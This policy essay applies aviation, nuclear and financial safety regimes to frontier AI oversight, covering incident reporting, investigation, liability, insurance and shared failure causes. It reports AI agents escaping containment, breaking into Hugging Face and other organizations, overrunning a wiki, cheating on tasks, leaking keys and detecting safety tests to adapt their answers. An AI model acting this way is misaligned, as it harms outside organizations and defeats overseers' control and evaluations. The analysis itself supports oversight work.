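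Automatic deadlines would work badly if examiners attached them to every finding. A company with 31 open findings may spend its time on the 25 easiest, so an AI agency would need something like the NRC's color ratings to mark the few that matter. The NRC can calculate its ratings, but an AI agency would have to assign them by judgment at first, and companies would dispute the red ratings.

Delegation could ease the shortage of experts if Congress copied the 2020 reforms from the start. An agency might deputize a few safety engineers at each AI company to confirm routine matters, such as whether a shutdown control works. The agency would choose these engineers itself, talk to them without their managers present and penalize anyone who pressured them. Its own staff should handle any question whose honest answer could delay a release.

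## Handling failures: reports, investigations and payment for harm

Even a company with many inspectors on site will sometimes have an accident. The accident then has to be reported and investigated, and the people it hurt have to be compensated. These tasks conflict, because people who expect to be sued over a mistake are unlikely to volunteer the details.

### Reports of near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

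The FAA began collecting reports of near misses in 1975, but pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send its Aviation Safety Reporting System about 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove the names and put many of the reports in a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as confusing runway lights, the analysts alert the people who can fix it.

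In return, the person who files the report gets limited immunity. The FAA can't use the report as evidence against them. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional, the report arrived within ten days and the person has had no other violation in five years. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

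Because the reports are voluntary, a rise in their number could mean more danger or more willingness to report. Information about near misses also does no good if nobody acts on it. After the January 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB analyzed data the FAA already had and found that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near Reagan National Airport 15,214 times in just over three years.

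Nuclear plants must call the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of an unplanned automatic shutdown, and within eight hours of some less urgent problems. For most significant events, they must also send a written analysis within 60 days. The NRC receives roughly 600 notices a year, including those from hospitals and other users of radioactive material, and posts most of them on its website.

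Compulsory reporting works well for events that leave a record, such as a reactor shutting down, but poorly for mistakes that only the people involved may know about, such as a pilot misreading a chart and noticing just in time. AI companies have both kinds of failure, so they probably need both compulsory and voluntary reporting.

### Investigations by the NTSB

The NTSB investigates more than 1,000 civil aviation accidents in a typical year, most involving small aircraft. For a major accident, it sends a team that takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The team gets help from engineers from the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the FAA because they know the aircraft best, but lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board's staff then write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause, usually one to two years after the accident.

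The NTSB needs to be separate from the FAA because the FAA's own decisions are often among the causes of accidents. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the floor. The head of the FAA could have ordered them but let the manufacturer deal with the door voluntarily. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

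The DC-10 case is the best argument for giving investigators the power to impose changes. But companies have less reason to fight an investigator who can't punish them, and the NTSB has no rules of its own to defend. The Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, must respond to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days. By the board's count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its more than 15,000 recommendations.

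### Payment under the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and electricity companies didn't want to build one if an accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million more after an accident and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. Reactor owners later took over the government's share.

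The money now comes in two layers. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country have to contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5 percent for legal costs. The NRC last adjusted the contribution for inflation in 2023. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total is:

$500 million + (95 × $158 million × 1.05) ≈ $16.3 billion

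Reactor owners have to contribute at most about $25 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeds $16.3 billion, the law only commits Congress to consider what else to do. Damage could easily exceed that amount, since the owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion (roughly $65 billion) in compensation.

In return for the cap, claims are much simpler for victims. After a large enough release of radiation, the plant's owner gives up most of the usual legal defenses, so victims must prove that the accident harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. The insurance also covers the plant's suppliers, so victims don't need to work out which company was at fault. After Three Mile Island, insurers opened an office nearby within days and paid evacuees' living costs. They eventually spent about $71 million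 on claims and legal costs, and no accident since has been expensive enough to draw on the shared pool.

The cap also works as a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for damage above it. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. That is small compared with the cost of running a reactor, but the estimate depends on the likelihood of a severe accident, which is much harder to estimate for AI.

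### Why honest reports and lawsuits conflict

Suppose that after a break-in, an engineer at an AI company writes in a report that the team had known about a weak network filter for a month. Both an investigator and a lawyer suing the company need to know this. If the lawyer can use the report in court, the next engineer will probably leave such admissions out.

Aviation law treats different kinds of evidence differently. NASA removes the names from confidential reports. Lawyers can't use the NTSB's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered and hire experts to interpret them. The board publishes a transcript of what the pilots said but not the recording, which a court will release to lawyers only if a fair trial requires it. None of these rules prevents victims from winning compensation. Boeing, for example, accepted liability in 2021 for the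 deaths in the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash.

The protection has gaps. Airlines also run their own voluntary reporting programs, and federal courts have disagreed about whether airlines must hand over those reports. One court recognized a limited right to withhold them in litigation over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another refused to recognize one after a 2006 crash in Kentucky.

Cybersecurity lacks such rules. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation so that attorney-client privilege will cover it. The lawyers also discourage technical experts from putting findings or recommendations in writing. These practices help the company in court but make it harder for anyone to learn from the breach. Several of the AI incidents of 2026 looked a lot like data breaches,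 so AI companies' lawyers have the same incentive.

### What AI companies have to report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies to report any "critical safety incident" and defines four kinds. The first two are death or injury resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury resulting from a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, the only one that doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

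Stealing a copy of a frontier model's weights would therefore not be a reportable incident unless someone got hurt. An equivalent nuclear rule would not require an operator to report stolen plutonium until someone had built a bomb with it.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to outside systems. A company must file a first report within two days of learning that its model played a role in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

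| | What people report | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Anything that seems unsafe | None, but immunity requires filing within 10 days | NASA, and then the public without names |
| NRC event notices | Emergencies, unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety equipment | 1, 4 or 8 hours | The NRC and, in most cases, the public |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly incidents that have already caused death, injury or huge losses | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which can share it with other officials |
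| EU code of practice | Serious harm and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The European Commission's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |

California's reports are exempt from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary without company names, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. The exemption keeps the reports from journalists but, unlike the NTSB's rule, doesn't stop a lawyer from using one in a lawsuit. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, but only if they have good reason to believe that the danger could be catastrophic or that the company broke the law. It doesn't offer an engineer who reports her own ordinary mistake anything similar to a pilot's immunity.

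The California law failed an early test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the state concluded that the attack didn't meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his tougher bill, SB 1047, two years earlier. That bill was much closer to aviation's approach. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behavior or a critical failure of its controls demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

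OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, sees SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence for later laws, but thinks California still has to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law with a reporting duty, and that New York's law will give companies 72 hours to report.

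A lower threshold could bury an agency in trivial reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports more than 100 solutions in which METR judged that a model had cheated, and a company that runs millions of tasks will see far more. A sensible rule might require an immediate report whenever an agent gets outside the boundary its developer set or reaches somebody else's computers, and a monthly count of all other incidents. A sudden rise in the count would be a reason to look more closely.

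### The incidents of 2026

At first, outsiders learned about the year's incidents mostly through luck and persistence. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

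Another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which people had edited about 20 times in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Like crash investigators without a flight recorder, they had to work without the agents' logs, which OpenAI held.

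Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already described publicly. It added that it and its peers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That was true, but a company that knows other people's websites are affected can tell the owners without such a standard.

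OpenAI has been quicker to disclose incidents at other times. The Hugging Face attack compromised accounts on four services, and OpenAI says it disclosed the attack the next day. In late September, after promising a framework for disclosure, it published accounts of several embarrassing incidents. In one, a model trying to cheat on a mathematical task publicly posted a researcher's access key. In another, agents used keys found online to get data from the Census Bureau.

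Other companies have had similar problems. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that Meta's models also reached real organizations during testing. These companies could have learned from each other, as TWA could have learned from United, but that depended on what each one chose to publish.

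The closest thing to NASA's reporting system is METR's catalogue. It includes 24 incidents from public documents and two that companies contributed anonymously. It isn't surprising that companies contributed so few, because anonymity is hard to provide in such a small industry. Thousands of crews fit the description when NASA writes that the crew of a Boeing 737 misheard an instruction, but if METR described a swarm of agents filling up an old wiki, most people in the field would guess the company. AI engineers also have no license to lose, so immunity from a regulator would mean little to them. They would need protection from their employers, perhaps through a law that makes it illegal to punish anyone for an honest report to a designated body.

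### September 20 as an aviation accident

OpenAI's September 20 incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, was a fairly pure near miss. The agent was supposed to answer questions using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on the internet's address system. The alarm went off quickly, but the automatic shutdown didn't work, so the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

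OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Its incident report said that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reported that work resumed on October 1, after 11 days. Instead of continuing to train the model involved, OpenAI decided to start again with a new run.

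The table sets these events beside what would normally happen after a serious failure of an airliner.

| Step in aviation | What happened after September 20 | Who has to do it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The airline stops using the aircraft, and the FAA can ground the whole fleet | OpenAI stopped the run and later paused similar work | Nobody, so it depends on the company |
| The operator immediately notifies the NTSB | OpenAI published a report within a week | The company, but only if the incident meets a legal definition |
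| Investigators take charge of the wreckage and recorders | OpenAI kept control of the logs and the model | Nobody |
| An independent board determines the cause | OpenAI explained the cause itself | Nobody |
| The FAA orders every operator to fix the same fault | Other companies could read OpenAI's report | Nobody |
| The FAA decides when a grounded fleet can fly again | OpenAI decided when to resume | Nobody, so it depends on the company |

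The incident probably didn't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. The agent got around a control, but it would be hard to argue that asking a chatbot for help involved deceiving OpenAI or showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework for complying with the California and EU laws covers internal models mainly when they might circumvent oversight. This was arguably such a case, which suggests companies could report these incidents if the law required it.

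An independent investigator would have started with the two and a half hours. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had introduced a rule that staff must pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. On September 20 the run continued for about two hours past that limit. Perhaps the person on duty thought the alarm was harmless, believed the automatic shutdown had worked, or didn't feel able to stop such an expensive run. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a faster off switch would fix only some of these problems.

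The investigator would also have had an advantage over the NTSB, which can't repeat a crash with the same aircraft. A developer that saves a copy of its model can put it back in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it looks for a way out. The results would need some caution, since a model may recognize the test. The agent's written reasoning is also useful, a little like a cockpit recording, although Fortune notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. A law could require companies to keep the model, its logs and its training environment for a year or so after any serious incident.

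OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping its most advanced work for 11 days over an incident that apparently hurt no one. The FAA, by contrast, let the 737 MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and a company with less money or a closer competitor might have resumed after two days.

### Nuclear-style liability for AI companies

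For most of the harm an AI model could do, American victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and show that the company had been careless. California could have changed this with SB 53, but the bill lost its liability provisions before it became law, after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

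Negligence law may be stricter than AI companies expect. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio. Few tugs carried one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent for leaving out a cheap safeguard even if its competitors left it out too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards therefore already have some legal force.

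The researchers, one of whom works at Hugging Face, also want AI companies to document their risks and decisions much more thoroughly. They argue that this would reduce both the danger and the companies' legal exposure. Their argument is compatible with the finding that lawyers discourage written reports after a data breach. Records made before an incident help a company show that it took care, while a frank account written afterwards helps the other side. An old memo about a danger that the company then ignored also helps the other side.

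Cristian Trout proposed a more direct copy of the nuclear system in a 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for the worst events, so victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, and developers would have to insure against it. The rules would apply to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one.

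Exclusive liability works well for a nuclear plant because the owner controls the site. Kierans and colleagues add that the owner remains responsible for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and think AI developers should likewise answer for misuse of their models. This is reasonable for a model on the developer's own computers, where the developer can watch for attackers and cut them off, but much harder to apply to a model that anyone can download. If only the developer is liable, a business that removes the safeguards has no financial reason to be careful, and developers might stop releasing open models. An exception for people who deliberately disable safeguards would help, but it would excuse the only party with enough money to pay for the harm.

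Kierans and colleagues also suggest capping liability for companies that earn a federal safety certificate. A cap might persuade companies to apply, but it would also reduce what they lose in the largest accidents, and so weaken their incentive to prevent them. It makes sense only if the certificate requires safeguards that lower the risk by more than the cap raises it, as the NRC ensures for nuclear plants.

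### When insurance makes companies safer

Suppose a hypothetical company could pay at most $20 billion in damages and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm. Halving that chance would cost the company $40 million a year and prevent an average of $100 million a year in harm. But because the company can't lose more than $20 billion, it would save an average of only $10 million a year in damages, so it wouldn't spend the money. Insurance could partly make up for this, but it can also make companies more careless.

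Now suppose the law makes the company insure against the full $200 billion. If the insurer sets the premium to match the risk, the company pays $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so it buys the safeguard. If the insurer charges every company the same amount, the safeguard saves the company nothing. The company then has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

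Trout explains in more detail when the good effect outweighs the bad one. Insurance helps most when a company couldn't pay for the harm, as in this case, when competition pushes companies to neglect safety, or when their founders are overconfident. It helps less with ordinary product faults, since customers already punish those. The insurer also has to be able to inspect each company, price its risk individually and refuse coverage. Insurers can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, since both reduce their payouts.

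Critics of relying on insurers point out, and Trout acknowledges, that insurers have set prices too low to win customers and have encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing risk. This is partly why Trout prefers a single, jointly owned insurer, which wouldn't have to compete on price. He would also forbid a company to meet the insurance requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, because the company would then be inspecting itself.

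The market probably won't produce such an insurer by itself. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Nuclear insurers also started with almost no past accidents to price from, and they offered $60 million in coverage while the government covered the rest. Congress could set up the same arrangement for AI, though taxpayers would carry most of the risk until the companies took it over.

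A shared pool is more plausible. To match the $15.8 billion that reactor owners would contribute, five AI companies would each have to promise about $3.2 billion, which the largest could probably afford. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $500 billion pool would need $100 billion from each company, due just after a disaster had wiped out much of their value. A $15.8 billion pool would compensate victims of a serious accident reasonably well but would barely compensate victims of a catastrophe, so insurance can't replace rules to prevent one.

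Sharing the cost would still give each company a reason to ask about the others' near misses. A mutual insurer could make incident reports a condition of coverage, much as the nuclear insurer uses INPO's inspections. It could then pass on the lessons without revealing everything to a company's competitors. But the insurer would have to be careful about what it wrote down unless Congress also protected its reports from use in court.

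## Checking that the layers do not fail together

Company safety staff, industry bodies, inspectors and insurers all miss some dangers. These layers protect people much better than a single layer would only if they tend to miss different dangers, so a regime's designers have to look for anything that could weaken them all at once.

### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason produced the best-known picture of layered safety. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

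Reason thought holes had two causes and that nearly every accident involved both. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a mechanic who leaves out a bolt. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier, such as a confusing manual or an impossible schedule. One latent condition can open holes in several slices. For instance, a fixed launch date can lead an engineer to skip a test, a reviewer to skim the results and an executive to overrule an objection.

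*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how the Swiss cheese model developed over about ten years under the direct influence of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall. The slices represent a reactor's physical barriers well, but groups of people less closely. Critics object that the model shows holes lining up without explaining why, so it can be made to fit any accident afterwards.

People in one layer also change their behavior because the other layers exist. Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with nuclear weapons, argued in a 2004 article that extra guards could make a nuclear site less secure. Each guard may pay less attention because the others are there, and each is one more person who might help a thief. An AI engineer might similarly skip a check because outside evaluators will test the model later, while the evaluators assume that the company has already run that check.

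### Three layers that each miss one danger in ten

Suppose a company's staff, an industry body and a government agency each miss one danger in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one danger in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that in 2 percent of cases a shared cause defeats all three, but each layer still misses one danger in ten overall. In the other 98 percent of cases, each layer must then miss (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.2 percent. The share of dangers that get past all three is:

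0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

The risk is now about one in 49, roughly twenty times higher than before, although no layer has become less reliable. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding another layer with the same weakness reduces it very little.

| Arrangement, with each layer missing one danger in ten | Dangers that get past every layer |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000 |
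| Three layers, with a shared cause in 2 percent of cases | 1 in 49 |
| Four layers, with the same shared cause | 1 in 50 |
| Three layers, with a shared cause in 1 percent of cases | 1 in 93 |

An inspector who reviewed the layers one at a time wouldn't notice the problem, because each layer has the same record whether the failures are independent or share a cause. The inspector would have to take a list of past dangers and count how many got past every layer. Among 100 dangers, the chance of finding at least one is about 10 percent if the layers are independent and 87 percent with the shared cause. The list is hard to compile because a danger that every layer missed is usually discovered only when it causes harm.

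The break-in at Hugging Face belongs on such a list. OpenAI's isolation failed to contain the model, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models, and the attack fell below the threshold in California's reporting law. One case can't show whether these gaps had a common cause, but this is a good one to examine first.

### Fukushima and shared interests

In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, warned managers that by their calculations a tsunami could reach about 15.7 meters, well above the plant's ground level of 10 meters. The managers asked for more research instead of building defenses. TEPCO told the regulator about the figure on March 7, 2011, four days before a wave of roughly that height hit the plant.

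Japan's parliament appointed ten people to investigate the Fukushima accident, including doctors, lawyers, a seismologist and a local resident. They held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, and concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator amounted to regulatory capture. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the early 1990s, officials considered requiring plants to be able to survive a long loss of electricity, decided against it, and had the electricity companies help write the justification.

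Japan also had an industry body, founded in 2005 and paid for by the industry, that reviewed plants. All three layers existed, but people in each had reasons to avoid an expensive shutdown or a public admission that the plants were unsafe.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator but a different owner. Decades earlier, one of the owner's engineers had insisted on building it almost 15 meters above the sea, and it survived. So a weak regulator didn't make disaster inevitable when people in another layer had judged the danger for themselves.

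In June 2012 the Japanese parliament voted to replace the country's two nuclear safety agencies with a more independent one, according to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*. In 2024 the new agency refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under it. This is some evidence that changing who a regulator answers to can change its decisions.

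### The 2008 crisis and shared beliefs

Before 2008, American banks, credit-rating agencies and supervisors mostly believed that house prices wouldn't fall sharply across the country. Bankers used this belief to price mortgage securities, and rating agencies used it to grade them. In 2007 the rating agency Fitch told an investor that its model would start to break down if prices merely stayed flat for a long time. That March, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages was likely to be contained.

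The rules also made one layer's judgment depend on another's. An American bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. Supervisors were therefore relying on ratings from agencies that the banks paid, and errors in those ratings led to errors in the capital requirements.

Conflicts of interest explain part of this, but many of the people involved seem to have been sincerely mistaken. In a 2014 paper, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied how 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. If these managers had expected a crash, many should have sold or at least put off buying. The researchers found little sign of either, and some managers had bought second homes or larger ones near the peak.

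Paying supervisors from a different source wouldn't have corrected a belief that almost everyone shared. Somebody in the system needed a reason to ask what would happen if house prices fell by a third, a question that bank stress tests now include.

### How often regulators are captured

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire the regulation they want. A rule may be worth millions to a company but only a few dollars to each customer, so only the company lobbies over it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, let no new company become a major national airline between 1938 and 1978. Its record supports critics who fear that licensing would protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from competitors. Capture can be reversed, though, as it was when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most of the large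 ones.

Evidence about individual officials is more mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2014 study of bank examiners by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues points to a different cause of leniency. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare the ratings each gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

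An AI agency could become lenient in the same way if its officials thought of the companies as national champions. Banning officials from taking industry jobs would do little to prevent this. Judge and Elahi's *Regulation fit-for-complexity* lists capture as one of several weaknesses in regulation. Others include too little variety in how officials think and gaps in knowledge that leave them "too cautious, too insular, too trusting".

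### Five questions for each layer

A reviewer can look for shared causes by asking where each layer gets five things.

| What a layer needs | What to ask | A warning from an older industry |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Can the companies it checks cut its budget or take their business elsewhere? | Banks could choose which agency rated their securities |
| Staff | Do its people expect to work for those companies later? | Retired Japanese officials took jobs at electricity companies |
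| Information | Could it discover something that a company hadn't told it? | Key FAA engineers didn't know about changes to the 737 MAX |
| Test methods | If another layer's tests were wrong, would its own be wrong too? | Capital rules relied on the agencies' ratings |
| Power to act | Can it stop something dangerous without another layer's consent? | The NTSB could only recommend a safer cargo door for the DC-10 |

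Complete independence would be a mistake, because a body that never hired from the industry would understand less. INPO's reviews are good partly because engineers from other plants take part. The questions are meant to check that the layers do not all depend on the same company, person or test. A layer that depends on the industry for staff should get its money or its information from somewhere else.

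A reviewer who asks only these questions will also miss a gap between two layers that each work properly. Judge and Elahi describe a lightning strike in August 2019 that cut power to over a million British customers for about 45 minutes. The transmission network responded as intended, but the outage tripped the control systems of 60 trains, and half of them couldn't restart until a technician arrived. So the reviewer also has to follow a few imagined failures from start to finish and ask who would be responsible at each step.

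### The AI arrangements of December 2026

The table applies the five questions to the arrangements that affect American frontier developers. An asterisk marks anything the developers supply or control.

| Layer | Money | Staff | Information | Test methods | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural: company safety teams | The company* | Its employees* | The company's own records* | Mostly the company's own* | Set by the company, whose leaders may be able to overrule them* |
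| Institutional: outside evaluators | Mixed: Anthropic pays Accenture*, but Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI | Their own | What the company agrees to show* | Partly their own | They can publish, within limits the company negotiates* |
| Governmental: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Government employees, with an adviser on the OpenAI Foundation's board* | Models that companies volunteer* | Its own | None |
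| Governmental: California | Taxpayers | State employees | Company reports* and whistleblowers | It holds companies to safety frameworks that they wrote* | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Governmental: European Commission | Taxpayers | Its own | Company reports*, though it can demand more | Company tests*, though it can run its own | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal from the European market |

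The companies supply most of the information in every row, so a company that misunderstood its own model could mislead all of these bodies without lying. Whistleblowers help, and the European Commission can investigate for itself, but only METR at Anthropic has anything close to an employee's view.

Test methods are the next most worrying column. OpenAI has said that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. The company, its evaluators and the government could therefore all pass a model because it detected their tests and adapted its answers, and a second team running similar tests would add little. Studying the model's internal workings would add more because that method fails in different ways.

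The same companies also help write the standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work with an international standards committee and a consortium led by a US government agency, and notes that OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The company's engineers know things that these bodies need to learn, but agreement among the bodies is weaker evidence than it looks if the same engineers advised all of them.

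The field is small enough for one person to connect several layers. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the people considered for scientific adviser to the planned Standards Authority included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's testing center. The companies had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. Both candidates are well qualified, and either might be a tough adviser, but the authority would have to certify auditors, and METR is one of the obvious applicants.

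The newest commitments come from the six companies behind the White House accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By the end of January, they are supposed to have minimum internal standards, and each also aims to convene an independent board committee. But each company chooses its team, hires its auditor and writes its standards, so one bad assumption by the company could affect everyone's work. The deadline for hiring the auditors is also a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

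Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and might benefit from strict accreditation, but finance has faced the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect those auditors, but AI has no comparable board.

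The power to act is weakest in the United States. The Commerce Department's center has fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority, according to The Next Web. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also finds Google DeepMind's lines of authority unclear.

Early in 2026, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) points out that no independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

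Three bills in Congress would change some of these entries. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, giving the governmental layer its own information as well as power. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organizations to check the models, so much would depend on who chose and paid those organizations. None of the bills had become law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

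### Competition as a shared cause

A race to release models first can weaken every layer without disabling any of them. Engineers hesitate to delay a launch, members of an industry body go easy on each other, and officials worry about falling behind China.

Even a temporary rush can do a lot of damage. Suppose each of three layers misses only 5 percent of dangers in nine months out of ten, but 55 percent in the tenth, when a competitor is about to release a better model. The average is still one in ten:

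0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

The share that gets past all three is:

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017

This is about 17 times worse than one in 1,000, and almost all of the risk falls in the rushed month. A regulator would therefore learn very little from reviewing the layers in a quiet month. The reviewer should look at the weeks before a major release and compare how many tests staff skipped, how many objections managers overruled and how long auditors had to read the evidence.

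Many employees doubt that their companies can resist this pressure alone. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

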